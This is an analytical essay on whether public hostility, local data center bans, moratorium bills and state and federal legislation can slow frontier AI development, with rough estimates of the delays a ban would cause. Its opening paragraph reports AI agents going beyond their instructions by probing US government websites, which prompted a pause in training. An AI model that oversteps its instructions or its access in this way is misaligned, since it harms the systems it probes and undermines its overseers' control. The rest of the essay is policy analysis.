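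OpenAI paused training for the second time in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The agents' behavior was the immediate cause, and pressure from lawmakers and experts may have made it harder to ignore. Public hostility probably contributed to that pressure, but there is no sign that hostility alone would have stopped the training.

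### Moral stigma, staff and money

The 2023 essay argued that public hostility could slow AI through shame more than through politics. It claimed that people avoid whatever they consider evil, and anyone connected with it. If AI put millions of people out of work, or helped criminals to kill, the public might see AI researchers as morally tainted. Friends and relatives would shun them, and many researchers would move to other well-paid software jobs that carried no stigma. The essay described AI researchers as especially vulnerable to shame because they were used to being admired.

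The stigma would then spread to the people and firms that dealt with them. Investors would sell their shares in a large company that owned an AI laboratory, and the falling price would push the company to close or sell the laboratory. Suppliers of chips, office space and legal services would turn AI companies away. Governments would also find it easier to agree on a ban, as they had with chemical weapons after the First World War. The writer thought all this could slow AI more than even very harsh regulation.

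Little of this has happened. Coxon left the industry, but he blamed the race between companies, not any stigma attached to his job. The best evidence on recruitment comes from Amodei, who has an obvious stake in the subject. He says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. He says he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

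If Amodei is right, the moral preferences of skilled staff affect AI companies because staff compare one company with another. The stigma described in the 2023 essay would fall on the whole field. A laboratory that expects the same contempt whatever it does can't attract more recruits by being more careful than its rivals. Campaigners who tell the public that all the companies are equally bad may therefore weaken one of the few pressures that seem to work, although they would reply that this pressure only makes the race slightly safer.

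Stigma could also change who stays in AI research. The essay observed that researchers in fields people condemn, such as the study of race differences, tend to be thick-skinned and disagreeable. If the same happened in AI, the people most troubled by AI's dangers would leave first, and the laboratories might become less cautious as they shrank.

Investors show no sign of shame, and the stigma is nowhere near what the essay described. In September, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI postponed its own public share sale, which Altman attributed to safety, but private investors were still ready to fund it. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The companies might have raised even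 more if people liked AI.

Customers haven't deserted either. Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row when Karpf wrote, and critics of the hostility strategy say that dislike does companies little harm if the people who express it keep using their products. This is a serious objection to a consumer boycott but a weaker one to political action, because an office worker who uses a chatbot because everyone else does can still want the law to restrain the company behind it. If people won't stop buying, though, hostility will have to harm companies mostly through government action.

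### Friction, and the claim that stopping is easier than starting

The LessWrong writer doubts that public opinion can create much policy by itself but thinks it is good at slowing or stopping things. Public backlash helped to stop Trump from repealing Obamacare in his first term, and sustained opposition ended the Keystone XL oil pipeline. Such opposition can have an effect even when particular measures fail. An AI company that knows it is unpopular has to worry that some mayor, state senator or attorney general will build a career on attacking it, and that any mishap will give them an opening. It may spend more on safety as a result, or at least on its image.

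If public opinion stops things more easily than it starts them, this asymmetry should tend to help people who want AI to go slower. The writer also thinks the asymmetry makes public campaigns less risky than lobbying, because a mistaken Congress can pass a bad law more easily than a mistaken public can force one through.

The fight over state AI laws is good evidence that opposition can block policies. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and later attempts to override the states have also met resistance. Hostility to AI was only part of the reason. Republican governors also objected to losing their powers, and child-safety groups wanted to keep existing protections. Lotz notes that the states have meanwhile led on AI regulation.

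States' use of that freedom has not slowed frontier AI much. California's 2025 law makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't limit what developers train. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before and asked a group of experts for advice, so the inside strategy probably contributed more to the law than public anger did. State investigations have tended to follow more familiar complaints. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools.

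A larger weakness of the asymmetry claim is that the asymmetry favors whoever is defending the status quo. The Keystone pipeline needed a permit, so its opponents could win by getting the government to refuse one. A company needs no federal permit to train a frontier model. Slowing it down would require Congress to pass a law or the president to act, and the usual obstacles to new policy would protect the company. In September lawmakers begged the Speaker of the House to keep the chamber in session to deal with AI, but Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes". White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that policymakers abroad were also divided.

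The asymmetry may also shift against the safety movement over time. Obamacare survived partly because millions of people had come to depend on it. If people come to depend on AI for their work or medical care, a politician who tries to restrict it could face similar resistance.

Political risk can still affect companies before any law passes. Berkowitz assumes that it did in explaining the September statements, and by November Amodei was proposing federal rules that states could go beyond. A company may instead spend money to defeat hostile candidates, as the backers of Leading the Future have tried to do. Opponents of AI can block data centers more directly, because data centers need land, electricity and often a local board's approval.

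## Whether blocking data centers slows frontier AI

Unlike most other critics of AI, opponents of data centers have already stopped construction. Developers canceled more than 25 American projects in 2025 after local opposition, according to a count by the climate and energy publication Heatmap, cited by Understanding AI. The projects represented over $50 billion in planned spending. They would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. That is about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that analysts expect American data centers to need by 2035.

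Heatmap also found that about 40% of contested projects are cancelled. That rate applies only to projects facing sustained local opposition, according to Bisnow's *Playing Catch-Up*, an article for the property industry. In January 2026, residents or activists were contesting 99 of the 770 data centers planned nationwide. If 40% of those 99 were cancelled, developers would lose about 40 projects, or 5% of all those planned. Some of the increase in cancellations since 2024, when Heatmap counted six, also came from developers proposing more data centers.

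Campaigners sometimes cite a larger count of 48 projects worth $156 billion "blocked or stalled", but such counts include projects that are only delayed. Kumar's *AI future needs responsible data centre regulation* reports that local groups blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) counts just over 20 cancellations in the first few months of the year, the highest quarterly pace on record. Most of the 75 projects had therefore probably not been cancelled.

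Opposition is also only one cause of delay, as the research group Data Center Watch warned in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that as many as half of the projects due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, and lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment among the causes. Money may become a bigger obstacle than power or equipment. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, cite a forecast that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If investors' decisions slow construction in 2027, campaigners may wrongly get the credit.

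### Moratoria, ballot measures and the Sanders bill

A data center moratorium is a temporary local, statewide or national ban on building new data centers. Towns and counties have gone furthest. By the summer of 2026, they had passed 54 of at least 63 attempted moratoriums, according to Debate Arguments, a newsletter for competitive debaters.

States have been slower. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it in April. On July 14, New York became the first state to impose one, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to a year. It covers data centers that use 50 megawatts or more, according to Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026). Developers had been taking projects to Texas when other states turned them away, but in August the state froze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until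 it completed an audit, as Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) reported. Governor Greg Abbott, who ordered the freeze, still lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for an immediate moratorium.

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers the same day, and the industry won only one of them. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, found that 21 were in Ohio. Piqua and four other Ohio towns banned data centers outright, and four more banned those using over 25 megawatts. Some measures in other states were only advisory. The results are good evidence of what people want near their homes, but a few dozen towns control little of the country's land.

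The national proposal is the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, which would freeze data center construction until Congress legislates on AI. The freeze has no fixed end date and would last until Congress "expressly terminates" it. It covers upgrades to existing AI data centers as well as new ones. Debate Arguments' *Resolved* points out that companies could easily evade a ban on only new sites by expanding existing ones, where most near-term growth happens. The guide also considers the bill's reliance on federal power a weakness, because states and localities make most decisions about where data centers go.

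In the spring, one forecaster jokingly gave the bill a "less than zero" chance of passing. Democrats will control Congress from January, which improves its prospects, but Trump could still veto it. In September, Sanders went further and introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar that addresses the catastrophic risk directly by banning superintelligence and temporarily pausing advanced AI development.

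### The estimate of five to ten hours

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has estimated that a one-year ban on data centers in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. That delay is between 0.06% and 0.11% of the ban's length. Masley, who cites the figure, thinks even that is too high, because the estimate assumes nobody would build the blocked data centers elsewhere.

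Masley doesn't give Narayanan's calculation. Suppose the average state would host one-fiftieth of the country's new computing capacity, and AI progress slows in proportion to the capacity lost. A one-year ban in that state would then delay progress by one-fiftieth of a year, or about 175 hours. The delay would be 5 to 10 hours only if 3% to 6% of the lost capacity would have contributed to frontier progress.

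That could be reasonable for a single state. Many data centers do ordinary cloud computing or run finished models for customers, and a frontier company that lost one site could give its research priority at the others. Moratoria also tend to spare projects already under way, as Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* notes. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so a ban on new projects would take a year or more to affect the supply of computing.

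The delay shrinks further if blocked projects move elsewhere. A developer that withdrew a proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar one in Stokes County, a hundred miles north. A reader of Understanding AI noted that the Stokes County plan covered 1,800 acres, compared with 120 in Matthews. If four-fifths of the blocked capacity reappeared in other states, Narayanan's figure would fall to one or two hours.

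But relocation gets harder as more places refuse data centers. Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* argues that bans hardly mattered while only Democratic states had them, because projects moved to places like Texas, and that this changed when Texas imposed its own pause. Developers could still go abroad, as OpenAI has with a gigawatt site in the United Arab Emirates. For safety campaigners, that may be worse than building in Ohio, because the computing would be beyond the reach of American law.

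### A national ban and a ban on a training site

Narayanan's small figure depends on companies having somewhere else to go. Under a national ban that also covered upgrades, they would have much less room to protect their research. The delay from a national ban therefore can't be estimated by multiplying the figure by 50, which would give 10 to 20 days.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts AI progress if growth in computing power, or "compute", slows. An AI system's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the system can complete 50% of the time. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, while the compute that developers used also grew exponentially.

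In their model, compute contributes to progress in two ways. It allows larger training runs, and it allows more of the experiments through which researchers find better algorithms (methods that get more out of the same chips). Algorithmic progress therefore slows when experiments do, after a lag of some months. The result is a simple relationship:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

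Because c is a constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. To check their theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family used one set of algorithms, which isolates the effect of compute. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers call this result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

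They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Under those forecasts, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the model is right, a year without growth in compute would delay progress by nearly a year, and a national moratorium would slow AI considerably.

The model assumes that compute, not research labor, limits the discovery of better algorithms. This rules out AI systems speeding up the research by themselves, a possibility that has become more realistic since 2025. Amodei says it is already happening.

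Suppose instead that algorithms kept improving at their recent pace during the ban. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* found that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. If compute normally triples in a year, algorithms account for about 62% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. A one-year freeze on compute growth would remove the other 38%, delaying progress by four or five months. If AI sped up the search for algorithms, the delay would be shorter.

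Masley says frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses and that, to his knowledge, no local block has yet affected one. If the dozen were equal and a ban closed one for a year, the field would lose about a month's worth of training capacity. But the effect on the frontier would depend heavily on which company used the campus. Closing a lagging company's site would not slow the leader, and closing the leader's would slow the frontier only until a rival caught up.

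The table sets out this rough arithmetic for a ban lasting one year:

| What the ban stops | Main assumption | Delay to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| New sites in one average state | None of them moves | 5 to 10 hours |
| New sites in one average state | Four-fifths move to other states | 1 to 2 hours |
| All growth in compute | Algorithms improve at their usual pace | 4 to 5 months |
| All growth in compute | Algorithms slow down along with compute | Up to 12 months |
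| One of a dozen training campuses | All are equal and none can be replaced | About 1 month |

The two national figures are too high for any ban that Congress is likely to pass. Companies could build abroad or finish sites that the law exempted. They could also spend the year buying chips and power equipment, then make up some of the lost time after the ban ended.

### Training, everyday use and better algorithms

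Masley thinks that restrictions on new data centers would mostly affect everyday use of AI, making chatbots slower and more expensive without affecting large training runs. The public would then have less experience of what the latest models can do even as the models kept improving, which he considers bad for safety.

The division between training and use is less firm than this suggests, because current AI chips can do both. A company short of capacity has to choose between serving customers and doing research. It might well protect the research, but customers provide the revenue that funds it. Outsiders have had little way to tell which a company would favor. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic now proposes to publish how it divides its compute, which would make this easier to judge.

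David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who wants an indefinite international pause, agrees that a moratorium on data centers isn't enough. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026), Krueger proposes that factories stop making chips that can train models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. People could then keep using AI while frontier development stopped. Governments would also have to find and control existing training chips, and Krueger and 26 co-researchers estimate that governments could locate more than 99.9% of them.

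Any restriction on computing becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with less of it. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities. He reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which was less than outsiders had typically guessed. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since a developer could do dangerous work in a smaller one. A commenter pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

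Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible if researchers need most of their compute to discover better methods and comparatively little for the final training run. Some evidence suggests that the discoveries themselves depend on scale. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves efficiency by 10 to 50 times at large scale, while some other innovations help little or even do harm in small models. Researchers confined to small experiments might never notice the best ideas. But a moratorium on new data centers would leave the companies' enormous existing ones running.

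### The moratorium as a bargaining chip

Some supporters would accept most of this and still want a moratorium, because they think companies would make concessions to end it. Understanding AI describes the Sanders bill as leverage for campaigners on AI safety, child welfare and labor rights. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, takes a similar view in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, which calls for a ban until public protections are in place.

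A ban can cost a company a lot of money even if it hardly delays its research. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data center a year late costs more than $500 million over the center's life, or over 5% of its value. At that rate, a year's delay to a one-gigawatt campus would cost more than $5 billion. A developer facing that loss has a strong reason to accept safety rules that cost less.

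The bill would also change who benefits when Congress does nothing. Companies can now keep training models for as long as legislators fail to agree. Under the moratorium, construction would stay frozen until legislators agreed, so the companies would have to lobby for a law. This is the best argument for the bill as a safety measure, and it doesn't depend on the delay estimates.

That leverage would be hard to get. A Congress willing to freeze a large part of the economy's investment would probably also be willing to regulate frontier models directly, without a freeze. Supporters can answer that a ban on new data centers is easier to explain and already popular, although Masley worries that voters would then regard the AI problem as dealt with. The "comprehensive" legislation could also be weak, because if the freeze became painful, Congress might pass almost anything that let it declare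 the moratorium over.

State and local bans give safety campaigners much less to bargain with, because the terms of those bans don't concern AI safety. New York will lift its pause once it has standards for data centers' effects on their surroundings, which a developer can meet without changing how anyone trains a model. Most residents would probably be content with that. Masley says very few opponents of data centers mentioned anything resembling AI safety when Heatmap asked them to give their reasons in their own words.

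## Whether public pressure makes AI policy better or worse

When Governor Hochul paused data center construction in New York, she said that the buildings threatened utility bills and natural resources and created uncertainty for residents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026). Public anger had produced a policy aimed at the effects of data centers, not at dangers from AI itself, such as catastrophic risk. Strategists disagree about whether public pressure normally leads to policies like this, and they work from four different models of how pressure turns into law.

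### Four models of how pressure becomes law

On the most hopeful model, experts already know what a good AI safety law would contain, and the only thing missing is politicians willing to pass one. If this is right, growing public concern should lead legislators to pass stronger versions of the laws that experts have been proposing.

jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), a newsletter post from April, offers some evidence about the will. Its writer visited Washington in February and again in late March. In that time the talk there went from policymakers being too paralyzed to act to policymakers scrambling for an AI agenda, and the complaints about missing political will stopped. But the people supplying the content were often not AI safety experts. Unions, environmentalists and social conservatives were all hurrying to produce AI plans, and the writer noticed that AI had become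 a reason to pass whatever someone already wanted. For Sanders it was an argument for single-payer health care or a tax on billionaires, and for the Pentagon an argument for government control over private companies.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht expects pressure from a broad movement to produce the wrong laws. He argues that politicians have less incentive to pass a useful law when the public's demands are vague. A politician has reason to pass a specific measure that a campaign demands if voters will reward it, and they will do so only if they connect the measure with what worried them. If voters just want somebody to regulate AI, they will reward any visible regulation, including regulation that does nothing about the danger.

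Leicht thinks a movement can't stick to precise demands for long, because the useful measures keep changing as researchers learn more. If campaigners had united behind a pause at the level of GPT-4, or behind rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, their demand would now be unworkable. A small group of lobbyists can drop an outdated demand, but people who joined a movement because of it may see the change as betrayal.

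Members of a public movement against AI also can't easily tell whether they are succeeding. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but nobody can directly observe whether the risk of extinction is falling. A company that keeps a powerful model off the market may seem to have given in, but the danger could grow if the company keeps using the model internally.

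A movement in this position is vulnerable to movement capture, in which other aims replace those of its founders. Leicht expects the new aims to be hostility to corporations, or concern about bias and the environment, because these are much easier to campaign on.

Leicht contrasts AI safety with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand. He said in September 2025 that the safety movement had no goal that large. A year later it had one, because legislators in Washington and London had introduced bills to ban superintelligence. A ban is easy to explain, and the demand for it doesn't change with every new model. Leicht's objection still applies to the details, because a ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and limits based on training compute go out of date quickly, as Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude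 models suggests.

Masley's main worry about useless AI laws is that they could displace better ones. He imagines one candidate who wants heavy regulation of the AI industry to prevent a catastrophe and another who wants to ban data centers, and he suspects that voters would think the ban was tougher on the companies. A politician who has supported a moratorium can already claim credit for acting on AI, so a later bill to regulate frontier models may look unnecessary. On this view, data center laws make frontier laws less likely because public attention is scarce. Masley says that he really doesn't know whether this would happen, and that voters might get both.

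Alex McCoy, the Humans First organizer, thinks safety advocates can't keep the public out of AI policy. He told Transformer that Congress will address AI one way or another, and that the organized constituencies that show up will shape the law. If safety advocates stay away, he expects legislators to leave out their concerns. He also doubts that they can win alone, because persuasion will never match the industry's money and influence without the backing of groups that have power of their own. On this view, a worry that millions of people share may produce no legislation if nobody has organized around it. Leicht counters that a coalition that took up every cause would push catastrophic risk out of any bill that passed.

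### Noisy politics and cascades of alarm

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business loses influence over policy when voters pay attention. He compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated corporate takeovers, a subject few voters cared about. In such "quiet politics", company managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed, because legislators knew less than they did and deferred to them. Politics becomes "noisy" when voters start to care. Legislators then have more to fear from the public than to gain from lobbyists, and the lobbyists' expertise counts for less.

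Mark Smith found something similar in Congress. *American Business and Political Power* (2000) examined several decades of issues on which American business was united. Voters noticed most of these issues, though, and the outcomes tended to follow public opinion.

Both books support the hopeful model's claim that public pressure can reduce an industry's influence over policy. They are less reassuring about whether the resulting laws will be good. Legislators who stop deferring to people who know more than they do may ignore independent experts as well as lobbyists.

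The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how alarm can distort policy in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example of it. When someone raises an alarm, others repeat it, some because they take it as evidence and some because doubt would make them look callous. Each repetition makes the danger easier to recall, which spreads the alarm further. Legislators may then spend heavily on a small risk and neglect a larger one. One of their main examples was Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built on a chemical dump. Alarm about it helped to produce the federal law on cleaning up toxic sites, although Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of harm to residents was thin. They accepted that such a cascade can also do good if the danger is real.

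When public pressure depends on what people can recall, human extinction, the most extreme danger from AI, is at a disadvantage against familiar concerns such as electricity bills. Hacking by AI agents is closer to the catastrophic case, and by the autumn of 2026 people could recall several examples of it.

### What people say worries them

Polls on why people worry about AI give Leicht some support. Transformer reports that extinction ranked last in every demographic group in the Seismic Foundation's survey. Job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance rank fairly high among the public's worries. Heatmap also found that few opponents of data centers mention AI safety.

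Public demand for action on AI is broad but so unspecific that a politician could satisfy it with almost any AI law. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports a Reuters poll, published in October 2026, in which most voters thought that Trump's administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted the government to write new regulations.

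But people who rank extinction last on a list of dangers may still want the government to prevent it. The lists also separate dangers that the law groups together. State laws on frontier AI cover cyberattacks along with other catastrophes, so a voter who fears cyberattacks can support those laws without accepting any argument about superintelligence.

### The 99 to 1 vote

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99-1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The moratorium had been the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies. The White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Its opponents included faith leaders, 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers, according to Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To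 Remove AI Moratorium From Budget*.

The margin makes the result look more certain than it was. The day before, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had reportedly reached a compromise with Ted Cruz, who championed the provision. By that evening she was a lead sponsor of the amendment to remove it, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Brown and O'Brien, reporting for the Associated Press, quoted a statement that just hours before the vote, the moratorium had looked as if it might survive. In the end, even Cruz voted to remove it. Once Blackburn had changed sides, senators had little reason to defend a provision that was going to fail, so the 99 votes don't show that 99 senators firmly opposed it.

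Leicht credits grassroots opposition with defeating the moratorium. That opposition reached the Senate through Blackburn and the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon, and he thinks it worked because senators believed it was genuine. He argues that a politician cares little about the 5,000 votes of an organized anti-AI group unless those voters reflect a much wider public mood. If safety groups had recruited and placed those voters, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the whole outcry as manufactured. PauseAI did campaign against the moratorium, but Leicht says its contribution was too small compared with Bannon's to discredit the rest of the opposition.

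The industry's defeat fits Culpepper's theory of noisy politics. But much of the noise came from officials and organized groups, many of them defending powers or laws they already had. McCoy's model explains this better than widespread public feeling does.

The stated reasons for removing the moratorium had little to do with catastrophic risk. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic sponsor of the amendment, cited robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Yet the vote left states free to pass the frontier AI laws that followed. Leicht's mismatch did no damage in this case because senators only had to keep or remove the provision, without writing new rules that they might have got wrong.

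### The rising price of preemption

Efforts at preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal ones, soon resumed. In December 2025 Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Meanwhile, preemption proposals in Congress began to offer something in exchange.

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, but also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted to go further, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*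 (2026). Their draft would also override state laws, but it would legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harm and let the government block unsafe models.

This change is good evidence for the hopeful model. Supporters of preemption had lost badly when they offered no federal rules in return, and a year later the drafts contained measures aimed at frontier AI. But AI systems also became more capable and more alarming during that year, which could have persuaded legislators even without public pressure.

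The June draft also met the kind of resistance that Leicht would expect from a broad coalition. Labor unions and consumer advocates objected to it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A strategist who cared only about catastrophic risk might have given up three years of state lawmaking in exchange for federal audits of the leading laboratories. But the coalition didn't clearly sacrifice a good law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

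### State laws on frontier AI

Only a handful of the thousands of AI bills in state legislatures each session deal with catastrophic harm, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California, New York and Illinois have passed the most important ones. The New York and Illinois laws follow California's in requiring safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers. The dates below come from KPMG and *Show Your Work* (2026), by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

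| State | Governor signed | In force from | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | September 2025 | January 2026 | No |
| New York | December 2025 | January 2027 | No |
| Illinois | July 2026 | January 2027 | Yearly, starting in 2028 |

New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement too. It was dropped during months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU center. The legislature later amended the law to match what the governor's office had asked for, as Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) noted.

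The Illinois law is relevant to catastrophic risk because its definition covers mass harm, and damage of more than $1 billion from cyberattacks or from a malfunction beyond human control, according to IAPP. But the law did not come from a popular campaign. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, describes closed-door talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had hired lobbyists in the state capital. Capitol News Illinois reports that lawmakers hoped to create a de facto national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists".

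Safety advocates were there as well. Scott Wisor of the nonprofit Secure AI testified that three leading companies had found in their own evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The House then passed the bill unanimously, Schweikert reported.

Culpepper's theory predicts that a law made this quietly will suit the businesses involved, and to some extent this one does. The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, not whether the framework is adequate. Some companies' frameworks are too vague to audit. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law.

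Even so, the audit requirement survived opposition from three technology trade groups. Endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic probably helped more than public anger did. Anger may have contributed indirectly, since a company that expects regulation has good reason to support a moderate bill before someone proposes a harsher one. However, the law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks the requirement could leave Illinois more exposed to a federal challenge than California or New York.

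The opposite of movement capture happened in the Illinois Senate, where catastrophic risk stayed in the legislation but the more popular worry about children using chatbots did not. A rival House bill, which Anthropic supported, added protections for those children. Mary Edly-Allen had sponsored a Senate version, but she switched to the narrower bill after negotiators identified what she called "recommendations and red lines". Negotiators can make that choice in private far more easily than leaders can impose it on a mass movement.

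### Chatbot and data center laws

The rest of the states' lawmaking follows public worries more closely. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws and 28 data center laws that states enacted by July 1. Fourteen of the AI laws dealt with companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Republicans controlled eight of the states that passed them and Democrats six. Most of these laws make the operator warn users that the chatbot isn't human and address risks such as self-harm.

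California then limited chatbot sessions as part of a set of child-safety laws (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Later in September, the state added protections for workers, which *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) called the first of their kind in the nation. In April, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bill to keep under-18s away from AI companions.

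By contrast, no state enacted a full frontier law in the first half of 2026. Illinois's governor signed one five days after Brennen's cutoff, and Connecticut passed only whistleblower protections for employees of frontier companies.

Leicht could cite these numbers, but Trump's December order makes them harder to interpret. The order listed child safety and data center infrastructure among the subjects on which Washington should leave state laws alone. Brennen thinks this may have encouraged legislators to work on those two subjects, although both would have attracted attention anyway. Some of the mismatch may therefore reflect what legislators thought the White House would accept rather than what voters would reward.

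The totals don't support the hopeful model either. By the same date in 2025, 39 states had enacted 121 AI laws. A year later, only 29 states had enacted any, even though more Americans thought that AI did more harm than good. Public pressure didn't produce more legislation, though federal threats may have outweighed it.

Data center laws changed direction in 2026, after 15 years in which states had done little except offer data centers tax breaks. Oklahoma told electric companies to make large customers pay the costs of serving them, Idaho restricted the water that data centers could use for cooling, and Washington removed a tax exemption for replacement equipment. Residents who had complained about bills and water got laws that addressed both. By their standards, public pressure improved policy, even though none of these measures affects how anyone trains a model.

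Masley's model also requires that such laws take attention away from frontier laws. The counts show little sign of this, since states had passed 27 data center laws by July 2025 and 28 by July 2026. New York has both a frontier law and a moratorium, but the bargaining that removed audits from the frontier law came before the moratorium, so the moratorium can't have caused it.

New York's experience fits Leicht's model better. Hochul accepted a weak version of a law that few voters had heard of, then took visible action against data centers in an election year. Fortune (2026) noted that her moratorium mattered for her reelection and for close congressional races. It was still milder than a bill from the legislature, which would have set the threshold at 20 megawatts instead of 50, according to Quartz (2026). In Maine, organized local interests opposed a moratorium, and the governor vetoed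 it because it would have blocked a data center in a town that had struggled since its mill closed.

### The next Congress

Congress may provide a better test of Masley's model in 2027. Democrats plan bills on electricity costs, independent testing of advanced AI and companies' liability for harm, AsiaOne reports. If the electricity bill passes and the others then stall for lack of interest, that would support his model. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, has named energy costs a priority. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging him for the leadership, has a plan that combines affordability measures with mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

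Van Hollen's plan also promotes the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill that predates the alarm about AI. This is the opportunism that jasmi.news described in April. Trahan's plans better support the hopeful model. She had put audits in her June draft, before the election produced a friendlier Congress, and now intends to push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards.

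Trump can veto any of these bills, and an override requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could instead attach AI rules to bills that must pass every year. He also thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Legislators have little time to design a law in a crisis, so they would probably use existing drafts. That makes expert drafting more valuable, even to strategists who rely mainly on public pressure.

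### Narrow groups instead of a movement

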